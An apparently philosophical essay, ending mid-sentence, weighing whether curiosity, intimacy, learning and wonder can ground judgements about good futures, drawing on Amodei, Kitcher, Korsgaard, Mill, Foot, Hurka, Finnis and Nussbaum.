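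The simulated population spent most of its time in one of two conditions. In one, about 85 per cent of people were altruistic, a similar share were hostile to outsiders, and three quarters of meetings between groups were hostile. In the other, about 15 per cent were altruistic and about 15 per cent were hostile to outsiders, so most people were selfish but peaceful. Tolerant altruists, the kind of people Gidley's human-centred futures depend on, were never common for long.

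Choi and Bowles claim only that a warlike disposition, if one exists, could have evolved alongside altruism. Nobody has found the genes they imagined. In their simulation, larger groups and more migration made hostile altruists rarer. They also note that teaching can redirect people's hostility to outsiders or override it.

A related hypothesis is that people are fairly gentle with their neighbours today partly because their ancestors killed domineering males. According to *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, our ancestors became able to do this safely, by acting together, shortly before 300,000 years ago, and selection then worked much more strongly against quick-tempered aggression.

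### The dilemma

If drives count because they are natural, then the desire for status and hostility to outsiders count too, and a future would be better in one respect for having more conquest in it. If only good drives count, then some other standard is needed to tell which drives are good. That standard could presumably be used to judge futures directly, and the drives would be unnecessary.

Culture can restrain violence, as the low rate of killing in modern states suggests, but it can also restrain curiosity, for example by teaching children not to ask their elders "why". The possibility of restraint is therefore not a reason to exclude one drive and keep the other. People who treat the drives only as a shared starting point can avoid the dilemma by agreeing to leave domination out, but their agreement is not a principled reason for excluding it.

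### Drives that build on one another

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suggests an answer at the end of *Machines of Loving Grace*, his October 2024 essay on the good that powerful AI might do. He notices that many attempts to imagine a good world end up describing roughly the same one. He thinks this is because people find it difficult to dispute their basic intuitions in favour of curiosity, autonomy, fairness and cooperation, and because these intuitions build on one another over time, which destructive impulses often do not.

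He begins with the claim that children shouldn't die of diseases we can prevent. From there, he thinks, it is easy to argue that everyone's children deserve this protection equally, and not hard to argue that people should join together and use their intelligence to provide it. He also starts from the widely shared view that people who attack others unnecessarily should be punished, and argues that this punishment should be applied consistently and systematically to everyone who does this. He adds that people should have control over their own lives. He argues that these intuitions, followed to their conclusion, tend to produce liberal democracies governed by law, although he does not call that result inevitable.

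This answer would be attractive if it worked, because we could tell good drives from bad ones by how they behave over time, without a separate standard. For example, each person who accepts that all children deserve medicine can help provide it, while each conquest makes enemies.

The step from preventing children's deaths to protecting everyone's children equally is much harder than Amodei suggests. Most parents in history would have accepted the first aim, but many would have rejected the second. The hostile altruists in the simulation would nurse every sick child in their own camp and then attack the next camp. The step is easy only for someone who already believes that all children matter equally. Amodei can appeal to fairness, which is on his list, but then fairness is what separates the good drives from the bad, and the dilemma returns. The argument about law has a similar gap, because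 a state can punish people both consistently and savagely, and well-organised legal systems protected slave owners for centuries.

The effects of destructive drives also accumulate. Conquered land supplies grain and recruits for the next campaign, and a title helps a noble family marry its children into other noble families. In medieval San Gimignano, rival families built about seventy towers, mainly to outdo each other in height. Amodei allows for such exceptions with the word "often". But some empires have lasted longer than any modern democracy, so he needs to say over what period the effects of the good drives accumulate better.

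Amodei finds support in Iain M. Banks's novel *The Player of Games* (1988). Its hero, Gurgeh, comes from the Culture, a rich and free society whose principles Amodei compares to his own. Gurgeh visits a cruel empire that chooses its rulers through a tournament, played in a game so complex that a player's strategy tends to express their philosophy. Gurgeh beats the emperor, and Amodei takes this to show that the Culture's values are a winning strategy even in a contest designed by a ruthless society.

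A novelist can make either side win, so the Culture's victory isn't evidence about real societies. The story also fits the lesson badly. Gurgeh's own government has sent him to destabilise the empire, as the Morning Star notes, and he becomes so addicted to the game that he overlooks the larger political scheme in which he plays a minor part. He had also cheated at home in pursuit of a record-breaking win. *The State at Play* (Horová, 2022) reads Banks's novels as a critique of both empire and civilisation. The Culture wins partly through manipulation and partly through a love of winning, and Amodei's argument is supposed to work without either.

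Amodei doesn't think the good side will win by itself. Earlier in the same essay he writes that the triumph of liberal democracy is "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely", and he wants democracies to secure military superiority through AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, his follow-up of January 2026, he calls it deeply unclear whether our social and political systems are mature enough for the power AI will bring. His critic North (2025) associates the original argument with Whig history, which tells the past as a steady advance toward liberty, and thinks the advance may have stalled. North also doubts that we can settle whether a society should rest on competition or cooperation. On his view, politics lets conflicting aspirations coexist without violence, and people don't all end up on the same side.

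Even if cooperation always won, that does not seem to be why people prefer it. If historians discovered that domination had been the winning strategy all along, few people would conclude that domination was good. Amodei's list also overlaps only partly with the four drives. It includes curiosity, and cooperation is close to intimacy, but it lacks wonder and new experience. His argument would therefore need additions to support the selection premise, even if it were sound.

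### Drives people approve of on reflection

Another answer is to count only the drives that pass reflective endorsement, which means still approving of a drive after learning what it is, where it came from and what it leads to. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard finds a version of this test in Hume, who thought that we still approve of our moral feelings after learning their origins. She goes further and argues that people cannot avoid the test because, unlike a hungry dog, a person can notice that they want to eat and ask whether the desire gives them a reason to do so.

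The test separates some drives quite well. A woman who reads that love of one's own group may have evolved through war will probably go on loving her sister. But she may become more suspicious of her dislike for the people across the river, because the theory can explain it even if they have done nothing wrong. Many cruel people also rely on false beliefs, such as that their victims feel less pain or deserve it, and become less eager to hurt them when they learn the truth.

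John Stuart Mill proposed a related test in *Utilitarianism* (1861). The better of two pleasures, he wrote, is the one that all or almost all people who know both decidedly prefer, leaving aside any feeling that they ought to prefer it. These competent judges must be able to enjoy both pleasures, so somebody who can't read can't judge poetry, and presumably somebody without friends can't judge friendship. The test looks useful here because some people have known both power and friendship, and one could ask them which they would rather keep.

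Many people who have known both power and the pleasures of friendship and curiosity would keep the power. Rulers, for example, seldom step down early to spend more time on the other two. Mill can't reply that domination is wrong, because he told those judging between pleasures to ignore what they think they ought to prefer. He argued that some people who know higher pleasures settle for lower ones because their capacity for nobler feelings has died, as a delicate plant easily does in poor conditions. This may often be true, but if anyone who chooses power must have lost the capacity for something better, no choice could count against the theory. Mill also admitted that the love of power is one of the things that make people unwilling to sink to a lower kind of life.

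A reflective aristocrat is a difficult case for both tests. A landowner might have read the history of his class and know that his ancestors took the land by force. He might know what his tenants earn, how much they resent him and how much they can suffer, and still approve of ruling them because he thinks a few splendid lives are worth many ordinary ones. Friedrich Nietzsche, who had reflected on the matter more than most people do, wrote in *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886) that aristocratic societies had produced every elevation of the human type so far. Mill himself asked, in *The Subjection of Women* (1869), whether any domination had ever failed to appear natural to those who held it.

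Korsgaard's reply to the aristocrat starts from what she calls practical identities, the descriptions under which people value themselves and act, such as landowner, father or Catholic. A man could lose any of these identities and still need reasons to act. They matter to him because of his deeper identity as a human being, a creature that needs reasons to live by. If he values himself as a landowner, she argues, he must value his own humanity, and then he must value the same humanity in his tenants, because one person's reasons also have force for others.

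The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected to Korsgaard's argument with the example of a loyal Mafioso, who lives by a strict code and would despise himself if he broke it. Korsgaard answered that the Mafioso really is obligated to follow his code, but has a deeper obligation to give up his way of life, which he would discover if he reflected far enough. The weak point in her argument is the step from valuing one's own humanity to valuing everyone else's. An aristocrat may agree that he must value his own capacity to choose but deny that this commits him to valuing his tenants'. If the step succeeds, it excludes domination through a principle of equal respect, which is not one of the four drives.

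On reflection, the four drives also don't deserve unconditional approval. From 1932 to 1972, the United States Public Health Service studied the effects of untreated syphilis on about 400 Black men in Alabama. The doctors misled the men about their illness and withheld penicillin after it had become the standard cure. Racism and career ambition played a part, but the doctors also wanted to know how the disease progressed. Intimacy can also lead people to exclude others, as when loving parents campaign to keep poorer children out of the local school. Most people who think about such cases approve of curiosity and family love only within limits, and those limits don't come from curiosity or family love themselves.

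### Ethics as a repair for failures of altruism

Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, explains where such limits might come from. In *The Ethical Project* (2011) he describes ethics as a practice that people invented tens of thousands of years ago and have been revising since. On his account, our ancestors lived in small groups, much as chimpanzees do, and had enough altruism to live together but not enough to do it smoothly. By altruism he means adjusting what one wants in response to what someone else seems to want. When a hunter kept a whole carcass or an ally failed to help in a fight, the group had to spend hours calming everyone down.

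According to Kitcher, people improved on this when they became able to follow rules. Members of a band could discuss what had gone wrong and agree on what to do next time. Every adult had to have a say, because a small band depended on all its members. Different groups tried different rules, and the more successful rules tended to spread. For Kitcher, ethics makes progress when it repairs failures of altruism better than before, much as medicine makes progress by treating disease better. This kind of progress doesn't require anyone to discover a moral truth that existed before people did.

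Kitcher's account gives a principled reason to exclude domination, because a dominator overrides what other people want, and ethics began as a way to repair that problem. A cruel person notices what others want and uses the knowledge against them. The account excludes the desire for status only when it requires ignoring other people's wishes, which seems right. A nobleman who wants the villagers to kneel has to ignore their wishes, but a singer who wants to be the best in her choir doesn't have to ignore anyone's.

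When good drives do harm, they do it for the same reason. The doctors in Alabama treated the men's wish to get well as irrelevant, and the parents at the school gate ignored other families' hopes for their children. We can judge each case by whether people are disregarding someone whose wishes should count, without deciding whether curiosity or love is good in general.

One difficulty is deciding whose wishes should count. If the early rules covered only members of the band, they did nothing for outsiders, and the hostile altruists in the simulation could have treated their own group very well. A powerful empire can also keep the peace without consulting the people at the bottom because, unlike a small band, it can manage without any one of them. Kitcher answers that human beings now affect one another across the whole planet, so humanity is in roughly the position of the original band, and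 he wants everyone to have a serious chance of a worthwhile life. The comparison with the band is plausible for wars and epidemics, which cross borders, but a strong country can still mistreat a weak one for decades with little trouble to itself.

A sceptic could also accept the history and ask why anyone should continue the practice, since the original purpose of ethics doesn't settle what we ought to do. Kitcher responds, roughly, that people still have to live together and still fail one another, and that nobody has offered a replacement that others would have reason to accept. This won't persuade the aristocrat that he is mistaken, but it gives his tenants a reason to refuse his terms and to say so in any discussion where they have a voice. That may be enough for a standard that many people are supposed to share.

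### What is left for the drives

Of the three answers, Kitcher's comes closest to escaping the dilemma. He accepts that people need something besides the four drives to choose among drives, and he proposes the requirement to live together on terms that take account of what others want. Amodei and Korsgaard need a similar requirement, but Amodei takes it from fairness without defending it, and Korsgaard tries to derive it from each person's regard for themselves. Kitcher derives it from a problem that people demonstrably have. He also keeps it close to the drives, because creatures with no altruism would never have started to repair its failures.

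The drives are still necessary alongside the separate standard, contrary to the other part of the dilemma, because we can't work out what to want from a rule against overriding other people. Nobody dominates anyone in the comfortable future, so the rule gives no grounds for rejecting it. We can find something missing there only if we think friendship and learning are worth having, and the drives are supposed to help with that. Kitcher himself thinks people began to ask what makes a life worthwhile as their ethics developed, and lasting relationships are a large part of his own answer.

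Under this standard, people would first reject any future in which some override the wishes of others, then compare the remaining futures by the four drives. A future in which a tenth of the people do the heavy work under guard would be rejected at the first step, however well it satisfied the drives of the other nine tenths.

However, the selection premise is only partly justified. The principled reason for leaving out cruelty and domination doesn't apply to comfort, which harms nobody and which most people want badly. Mill's judges, people who have known both a comfortable life and a curious one, might provide a reason to exclude comfort if they reliably preferred the curious life. Oishi's surveys don't settle this, because they didn't sort people by which kinds of life they had tried. Without evidence of such a preference, comfort has as good a claim to be on the list as wonder.

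## Human nature as the source of what is good

A defender of the four drives could justify leaving comfort off the list by showing that what is good for people comes from their nature, and that comfort plays no deep part in that nature. Philosophers call theories of this kind perfectionist. Thomas Hurka (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) distinguishes a broad and a narrow sense of the word. Perfectionists in the broad sense simply list goods such as knowledge and difficult achievements, while those in the narrow sense add that these things are good because they develop something fundamental in human nature. Only narrow perfectionism supports the strongest form of the value premise, that the objects of the drives are good because of human nature.

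A perfectionist can say that people in the comfortable future still need learning because they are still human. But this argument depends on an account of human nature and a reason to think that developing that nature is good.

### Aristotle's function argument

Aristotle, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, starts from what people pursue for its own sake. They want money for what it buys. They choose honour and pleasure partly for themselves, but also because they expect to be happier for having them. Nobody chooses happiness in order to get something else, so happiness is the highest good. Aristotle admits that this is nearly a platitude, because people disagree about what happiness is. His next argument is supposed to say more:

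1. If something has a function, as a flute-player or a sculptor does, its good lies in performing that function well.
2. Human beings have a function.
3. That function must be peculiar to humans.
4. Plants also feed and grow, and horses and oxen also perceive, so the human function is neither of these.
5. What remains is a life of activity guided by reason.
6. A good lyre-player does what any lyre-player does, but with excellence, for which the usual translation is "virtue".
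7. The human good is therefore rational activity in accordance with virtue, over a complete life.

Aristotle supports the second step mainly by asking whether a human being could lack a function when carpenters, tanners, eyes and feet all have one. But carpenters have a function because other people want tables, and an eye has one because it serves the rest of the body. Neither comparison shows that a whole human being has a purpose. Sympathetic readers take "function" to mean a characteristic activity. This makes the step more plausible but leaves it unclear why doing that activity well should be good for the person who does it, since someone can play the lyre excellently and still be miserable.

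The third step has a different weakness. Fletcher points out in *Perfectionist Theories of Well-Being* that if no capacity is unique to humans, this test implies that there is no human nature. It also makes our good depend on facts about other animals. If biologists found that whales could reason, reasoning would stop being the human good. And some activities that are unique to humans are not admirable. Bernard Williams suggested in *Morality* (1972) that this method could just as well identify killing things for fun as the human good.

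Even if the argument worked, it would support the four drives unequally. It supports learning most, and Aristotle later ranks contemplation above every other activity. He introduces intimacy separately, when he says that a good life must be sufficient for a person together with parents, children, wife and friends, because humans are born for citizenship. That is a claim about human nature, but sociability is not unique to humans, since wolves are social too. The argument supports the drive toward experience least, because its fourth step sets perception aside as something we share with horses. The same reasoning might exclude comfort from the list, but it would also exclude tasting food and feeling the wind on a hill.

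### Judging a living thing by its kind

The philosopher Philippa Foot gave this approach its best-known modern form in *Natural Goodness* (2001), drawing on the work of her student Michael Thompson. Foot and Thompson start from ordinary statements about living things, such as "the cat has four legs" or "wolves hunt in packs", rather than from anything peculiar to humans. Millum (2006) explains in *Natural Goodness and Natural Evil* that such statements are unusual because they describe a species rather than a particular animal, use a timeless present tense, and can't be restated as claims about all, most or some members of the species. For example, "humans have 32 teeth" is true even though a great many humans have fewer.

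Such a statement sets a standard. Because worker bees have stings, a worker bee without one is defective, but a wolf without one is not. Thompson argues that this is more than a manner of speaking, because we can't even recognise what an organism is doing without some such standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018), to see an animal as eating, we have to take it to be swallowing something that normally nourishes its kind. Similarly, we need some idea of how a fern grows to tell its own growth from a growth caused by blight. A rubbish heap can also grow, but it can't grow badly because no such standard applies to it.

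Foot judges a living thing only by features that contribute to the life of its species, which for plants and animals means development, self-maintenance and reproduction. Hearts make a sound, but a silent heart that pumped blood would be a perfectly good heart. A blue tit that lacks the blue patch on its head isn't defective, because it can live as other blue tits do. Foot judges each feature by its general role, so speed is good in deer even if a fast deer happens to run into a trap. A defect needn't harm the animal that has it. Levy (2009) gives Foot's examples of a honeybee that doesn't dance to guide the others to food and a wolf that eats with the pack without helping it hunt.

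Foot judges people in the same way. Humans depend on one another for help, so they need some way to commit themselves, such as promising. A person who breaks promises freely has a defective will, much as the free-riding wolf is defective. Reason changes what the standard applies to, because people act on what they *think* good and can give reasons for it. For example, Foot holds that being unable to have children is a defect in a human being, but that choosing not to have them isn't a defective choice. She also thinks that people need enough imagination to follow stories, join in songs and laugh at jokes. A population without these abilities might survive and reproduce but still be deprived. She could say the same of people in the comfortable future, however content they were.

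Rosalind Hursthouse makes the standard more systematic in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999). She evaluates social animals by how well they are equipped for their own survival, the continuation of the species, characteristic enjoyment and freedom from pain, and the good functioning of the group. Human virtues are traits that serve these four ends in a rational way. Intimacy meets this standard well because families and friendships serve all four ends. Comfort also counts, since freedom from pain is part of the third. Hursthouse considers but rejects contemplation as a fifth end for rational animals, so learning counts mainly because it is useful or enjoyable. Aristotle ranked learning highest, so two theories from the same tradition, both based on human nature, differ on which drives matter most.

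Disagreements like this do not show that the whole approach fails. In *Three Degrees of Natural Goodness*, Thompson separates three claims that Foot runs together. Roughly, the first is that we judge living things by the standards of their kind, the second is that we can judge human will and reason in this way too, and the third is about what the human standard requires, such as justice. Someone could accept the first two and still deny that humans need wonder, so a defender of the four drives has to argue that the human standard includes each of them.

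Being a good member of a kind is also different from having a good life. Von Kriegstein (2024), in *Perfection and Success*, notes that Foot and her followers are mostly concerned with being a good member of a kind. A bee that dances well helps the hive find food but gets nothing extra for itself. By analogy, an incurious woman might be a poor example of a human being without missing anything that would make her life better. The claim about the four drives requires that she is missing something. Foot makes that point when she calls people without songs and stories deprived, but the comparison with bees and wolves doesn't establish it.

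### Traits that are natural and bad

Millum argues that Foot's standard gives the wrong results for morality. Foot and Thompson insist that a trait's function is its place in the life of the species now, whatever its evolutionary history. Millum thinks biologists have a better account, in which a trait's function is what its earlier versions did that led natural selection to preserve it. Sparrows have mottled feathers because such feathers hid their ancestors from predators, so the feathers' function is camouflage. Biologists can sometimes test such claims, but Foot gives no way to find out whether her descriptions are true.

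Millum argues that the best amount of a trait is rarely the greatest amount. A deer with longer legs and less fat would run faster, but it would take longer to grow and have smaller reserves, so selection settles on a compromise. Similarly, a man who never keeps his promises will soon have nobody to deal with, while a man who always keeps them will be exploited. The man who does best is honest with friends and business partners, but cheats strangers he won't meet again when he can do so unnoticed. If that is how a well-functioning human behaves, we would have to criticise people for being kind to strangers or for failing to take advantage of the weak. Millum thinks this is absurd, and concludes that "healthy" and "morally good" express different kinds of judgement.

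The simulation by Choi and Bowles supports the same conclusion, because the people who did best in it were generous to their own group and hostile to outsiders. Millum's reasoning also applies to the four drives. Natural selection presumably favoured curiosity only as far as it helped people get food, safety or mates. People in the comfortable future might well have that much curiosity already, so by this standard it wouldn't matter if they lost their schools.

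Foot's defenders reply that Millum's objection misunderstands her. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, she doesn't measure human goodness by survival and reproduction. Justice may require someone to die or remain childless, and she says that human good differs from the good of plants and animals. People judge what humans need from an understanding of what a good human life is like, which biologists couldn't provide by measuring reproductive success.

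This is a fair reply on Foot's behalf, but it weakens the strongest form of the value premise. If we have to know what a good human life is like before we can describe human nature correctly, we can't learn from that description that friendship belongs in a good life. Foot's defenders add that evaluation and description are inseparable even for plants, since a botanist who describes a healthy fern already has a view of how ferns ought to grow. That seems right, but the botanist can check this view by seeing which ferns wither, and we have no similar way to check the view that an incurious but healthy person is living badly.

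### Whether one can still ask why

"Humans by nature seek company, so company is good" seems to derive an "ought" from an "is", a step Hume questioned. Foot answers that describing a living thing can already involve evaluating it. If oaks need deep roots to stay upright and this oak has shallow ones, it has bad roots, and we need no separate premise about the value of oaks. She follows Peter Geach, who argued in 1956 that "good" works like "big". A big mouse is not a big animal, and we likewise have to know what kind of thing something is before we can call it good.

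Moore's objection is harder to answer in this way, because people can agree on what human nature is and still sensibly ask whether it is good to develop it. Hurka (2003) observes in *Moore in the Middle* that the rhetoric of Moore's 1903 book suggests a clean break with earlier ethics. But Moore still valued the things the four drives aim at. He thought that the love of friends and the enjoyment of beauty were by far the greatest goods we know, but denied that their goodness follows from anything else.

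A perfectionist can answer Moore with the example of water. For centuries people could sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it was. Goodness might similarly turn out to be the development of human nature, even though the two terms differ in meaning. This reply shows that Moore hasn't refuted the theory, but it gives no reason to believe the theory. Chemists discovered the nature of water by splitting it into hydrogen and oxygen, but it is hard to say what would count as a similar discovery about goodness.

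In *Two Sorts of Naturalism* (1995), John McDowell imagines a wolf that acquires reason. Wolves need to cooperate when they hunt, and an ordinary wolf joins in without asking why. The reasoning wolf can notice that it would be safer to hang back and eat its share later. If someone tells it that wolves hunt in packs, it can agree and still ask why *it* should. A being that can reason can question any of its natural tendencies, so a fact about its nature can't alone settle what it should do.

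In her later work Foot answered, in effect, that the standards of good reasoning depend on the species. On this view, people who ignore what human beings need are reasoning badly, just as they are when they risk their whole future for a passing whim. She discusses a young farmer from the Sudetenland who chose execution over service in the Nazi SS. His choice was plainly against his interests, but Foot was more confident that it was rational than she was in any theory that implied otherwise. On the same view, a wolf that let its pack go hungry would be reasoning badly by the standards for wolves. Critics ask why anyone should care about meeting their own species' standards of reasoning, and the same question applies to the wolf.

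McDowell answers that upbringing gives people a "second nature". A child who has learned to be a friend sees a friend's trouble as a reason to help, and doesn't need to derive the reason from facts about the species. Aristotle similarly wanted only people with good habits at his lectures on ethics. This answer works for people who already love company and knowledge, but not for people who grew up in the comfortable future, because their upbringing taught them to see nothing wrong with it.

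### Hurka's perfectionism

Hurka avoids Hume's objection by explicitly stating the missing premise, that developing human nature is good, and keeping it separate from his account of what human nature is. He recalls in *Five Questions about Normative Ethics* (2014) that he wanted to rehabilitate an old idea using Saul Kripke's work on essential properties. An essential property is one a thing must have to be what it is. For example, gold must have atomic number 79, but it needn't be valuable.

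In *Perfectionism* (1993), Hurka defines human nature as the properties that are essential to humans and depend on their being living things. This excludes accidental properties, such as speaking French, and essential properties that we share with rocks, such as taking up space. The properties that meet both conditions are bodily functioning, the capacity to form justified beliefs (theoretical rationality), and the capacity to form and carry out plans (practical rationality). Other animals may share these properties, so the theory would still hold if whales turned out to reason. In his theory, a good life develops all three to a high degree.

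The bus mechanic in the harder future does well by Hurka's standard because of her half-finished geology course. Climbing a hill also counts, as physical exercise. Friendship qualifies only indirectly, perhaps because friends know a lot about one another and make plans together, but most people value their friends for other reasons. Wonder doesn't clearly develop any of these capacities. Hurka also denies that treating others well is necessarily part of a person's own perfection, although his theory can require each person to promote everyone's development. An intelligent, athletic tyrant might have a very good life on this theory and still act wrongly.

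Even learning fits less well than it first appears. Hurka argues that the best exercise of theoretical rationality is having many true, justified beliefs that are connected in complex ways. Von Kriegstein objects that careful reasoning doesn't guarantee truth, because evidence can mislead. Suppose two geologists study their samples with equal skill, but somebody has forged one set. Both exercise the same capacity equally well, but only one learns anything about the rocks. On Hurka's theory, the skilled search seems to matter more than the knowledge, yet people who want to learn want a true answer. Von Kriegstein thinks perfectionists should accept that success adds no value. But most people think it is better to know the truth than to be blamelessly wrong, even when only luck makes the difference.

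Philip Kitcher's *Essence and Perfection* (1999) criticises Hurka's theory. The theory is meant to explain why certain things are good by appealing to human nature, so it needs a definition of human nature that doesn't depend on judgements about what is good. A theorist who defines it honestly in this way will probably include some properties that nobody thinks worth developing. If the theorist then changes the definition to exclude them, the explanation rests on judgements about value instead of on human nature. The problem is worse if species have no essences, as most philosophers of biology now think.

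Hurka can reply that people may find his principle about value convincing in itself, and he argues for it in the first part of his book. Someone who accepts the principle on those grounds can reasonably refine the definition of human nature afterwards. Von Kriegstein agrees, but points out that the perfectionist can then no longer cite the theory's match with our ordinary list of goods as evidence for it, because the theorist has adjusted the theory to fit that list.

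According to von Kriegstein, the philosopher Dale Dorsey doubts that any account of human nature, however convincing, would change our considered judgements about what makes a life go well. Suppose biologists found that bearing grudges was essential to human beings and that friendship wasn't. Hardly anyone would give up their friends and start bearing grudges. If that's right, people don't believe that friendship is good because it belongs to human nature, and the strongest form of the value premise doesn't describe why they value it.

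### Finnis's and Nussbaum's lists

The two best-known modern lists of human goods aren't derived from human nature. John Finnis, a legal philosopher in the tradition of Aquinas, lists seven basic goods in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980). He holds that anyone who reflects on them can see that they are worth pursuing, without inferring this from facts about human nature. His main argument, which concerns knowledge, is that someone who seriously asserts that knowledge isn't worth having apparently thinks that truth is worth stating, and so undermines their own claim. But a sceptic can want to get one question right without thinking that knowledge in general is good in itself.

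Martha Nussbaum's list of ten central capabilities has a different purpose. These are the things people must be able to do or be to live with dignity, and she argues that governments should secure them for everyone up to a threshold. She lists capabilities because people should be free not to use them. A fasting monk, for example, goes hungry as a starving man does, but the monk could choose to eat. The table shows where the four drives appear on each list.

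| Drive | Finnis's basic goods | Nussbaum's central capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | Aesthetic experience, in part | Senses, imagination and thought; bodily integrity, which includes moving about freely |
| Intimacy | Friendship | Affiliation; emotions, which include attachment to others |
| Learning | Knowledge | Senses, imagination and thought, which include education |
| Wonder | Aesthetic experience; religion, in part | Senses, imagination and thought, in part; other species, in part |
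| None | Life, which includes health | Life; bodily health |
| None | Play | Play |
| None | Practical reasonableness | Practical reason |
| None | None | Control over one's environment |

All four drives have some counterpart on both Finnis's and Nussbaum's lists. Intimacy and learning have the clearest counterparts, while wonder has no item of its own on either list. Finnis and Nussbaum both drew heavily on Aristotle, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked from separate sources. Neither list names comfort, although Nussbaum's includes adequate shelter and the avoidance of needless pain, which the harder future doesn't fully provide.

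The items in the last four rows are harder to explain by the four drives. Health is the most obvious omission, since a child who dies of measles cannot pursue any of them. Most people would rather not be ill even if illness left their friendships and studies intact, which suggests that health is not merely instrumental. Play is also hard to explain, since adults who spend Sunday afternoon at a bad game of football may not learn anything, be close to their teammates or feel wonder.

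Nussbaum defines control over one's environment as taking part in politics, holding property and being able to seek work on equal terms with others. A future could satisfy all four drives without any of this. A kind owner might give his servants excellent libraries, plenty of travel and time with their families, and they would still have no say in how they lived. The drives alone would not rule this out, though it would fail the test that rejects futures in which some people override the wishes of others. The four drives could also be satisfied without practical reason, which is the ability to form one's own idea of a good life and plan for it.

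Nussbaum's list of human capabilities includes living with care for animals, plants and the natural world. Wonder covers only part of this, since people who had only recordings of whales could still feel wonder at them. If the drives toward experience and wonder can be satisfied without living whales, the standard gives no reason to oppose their extinction unless something is added to the drives.

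Nussbaum says in *Creating Capabilities* (2011) that she doesn't derive her list of capabilities from human nature. She leaves out the human capacity for cruelty, for example, because it isn't worth protecting. When she asks what a truly human life requires, she means which abilities matter so much that a life without them would fall short of human dignity. She can learn from biology what people are able to do and what happens to them without food or company, but she chooses the items by evaluating them. Finnis's appeal to what people can see on reflection is also evaluative. For the four drives to resemble these lists, the value premise has to begin with a judgement that certain things are worth seeking, and it can't rest only on the fact that humans seek them.

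### The political misuse of human nature

Appeals to human nature have also done great harm. In the function argument, Aristotle distinguished between having reason and being able to obey it. He used a similar distinction in the *Politics* to defend slavery. He claimed that some people can follow others' reasoning but can't deliberate for themselves, and that such people are better off as slaves. He thought women could deliberate, but without authority. At Valladolid in 1550 and 1551, Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda used Aristotle's theory to defend the Spanish conquest of the Americas. In 1861 Alexander Stephens, the vice-president of the Confederacy, called slavery the natural condition of Black people.

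In 1873 the United States Supreme Court let Illinois keep Myra Bradwell from practising law. In a concurring opinion, Justice Joseph Bradley wrote that women's natural timidity and delicacy made them unfit for many occupations. The same year Edward Clarke, a Boston doctor, argued in *Sex in Education* that hard study could damage a girl's reproductive system. Clarke used a claim about women's nature to conclude that one of the four drives, learning, should count for less in girls.

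One reply is that these claims were false and better evidence refuted them. A survey of 705 American women graduates, published in 1885, concluded that college did not in itself harm women's health. Opponents of slavery and of women's subordination also appealed to human nature. Bartolomé de las Casas argued against Sepúlveda that the peoples of the Americas were as rational as any others, and Mary Wollstonecraft argued in 1792 that women had the same reason as men but not the same education. Without some idea of what people have in common, it would be harder to say what slave owners got wrong.

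This reply is correct but incomplete. The false claims all favoured the people who made them, and existing social arrangements made the claims look like observations. Slaves rarely showed their ability to plan their own lives, because their owners didn't let them. In a town where no girl goes to school, "women keep house" can sound as plain as "wolves hunt in packs". Foot's method begins from what a species characteristically does, so anyone who applies it to humans must first work out which habits people would keep if nobody forced them to.

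Strong feelings are also an unreliable guide. The bioethicist Leon Kass, who opposes human cloning, argues that disgust can reveal a violation of human nature before anyone can explain it, an idea he calls the "wisdom of repugnance". Goldin (2023), in *Human Nature and the Transhuman*, objects that this idea too easily supports irrational bias, and Nussbaum also strongly opposes it. For example, many white Americans once felt the same disgust at marriages between Black and white people.

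Nussbaum avoids these dangers by asking people to agree on less. She adopts John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same political principles for different reasons. A Catholic may support the capabilities because God made humans in his image, and an atheist because suffering and waste are bad. Neither has to accept the other's account of human nature. She also treats her list of capabilities as open to correction. After talking with women in India in the 1990s, she gave more weight to bodily integrity and to control over one's environment, including the right to own property. An outsider who studied only what Indian women typically did might never have made that change.

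A patriarch who thinks his daughters should not own land does not share the consensus that Nussbaum appeals to, and she can exclude him only by assuming that his daughters count as much as he does. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), she also doubted that someone in a permanent vegetative state is living a human life, and so came close to the kind of exclusion that the appeal to agreement was meant to prevent.

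Still, her proposal is safer than a theory on which experts discover what humans are for, because the people affected can object to an item and have it changed. It also uses the list as a shared starting point instead of deriving the goods from human nature. Someone who judges futures by the four drives could do the same, as long as others may add to the list. The four drives don't include property rights, for example, which some Indian women asked for.

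## Drives as evidence of what is good

Even if human nature doesn't make friendship or knowledge good, people's attraction to them could still be a sign that they are good. A doctor who suspects an infection because of a fever can confirm it by finding the bacteria. Nobody has a comparable test for goodness, so anyone who treats the drives as evidence has to explain why they are reliable.

### Mill's proof

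The best-known version of this idea comes from Mill's *Utilitarianism*. Mill admits that nobody can prove a claim about ultimate ends in the ordinary sense, and compares such claims to claims about what people can perceive. The only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, or that a sound is audible is that people hear it. Similarly, he writes, "the sole evidence it is possible to produce that anything is desirable" is that people desire it.

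Moore quotes and attacks this passage in the chapter *Hedonism* of his 1903 book. "Visible" means "able to be seen", but "desirable" means "worth desiring". The fact that people desire opium shows that they *can* desire it, but not that they should. Mill seems to have shown that people can desire happiness and then claimed that it is worth desiring.

Modern defenders of Mill, such as Crisp (1997), emphasise the word "evidence". They read Mill as treating desire as evidence of what is desirable, not as the definition of "desirable". On this reading, he thinks that claims about ends, like claims about facts, have to start from some human faculty. People consult their senses about what exists and their desires about what is worth having. Both can mislead them, as when a straight stick looks bent in water or opium looks attractive to an addict.

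This reading answers the charge of wordplay, but it exposes another weakness. People trust their eyes partly because they know how eyes work. Light travels from a tree to the retina, so someone who sees a tree is usually near one. Mill doesn't explain how a thing's worth would lead people to desire it.

Desire is also evidence that things outside the four drives are good. Mill says that people want money, power and fame for their own sake, and that some want them more than anything else. Money is at first desirable only for what it buys, but people come to love it for itself. Mill accepts that power can become part of a person's happiness in the same way, and would restrain the love of power only where it does more harm than good to the general happiness. He does discount what people do merely from habit, which "affords no presumption of being intrinsically good". This exception covers a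 smoker who lights a cigarette without wanting it, but not most people who seek power, because they do want it.

### How much a drive can show

Probability theory gives a precise test for whether something is evidence. Let G be the claim that X is good, and let D be the finding that people have a lasting drive toward X. According to Bayes's rule, someone who learns D should update the odds they give to G as follows:

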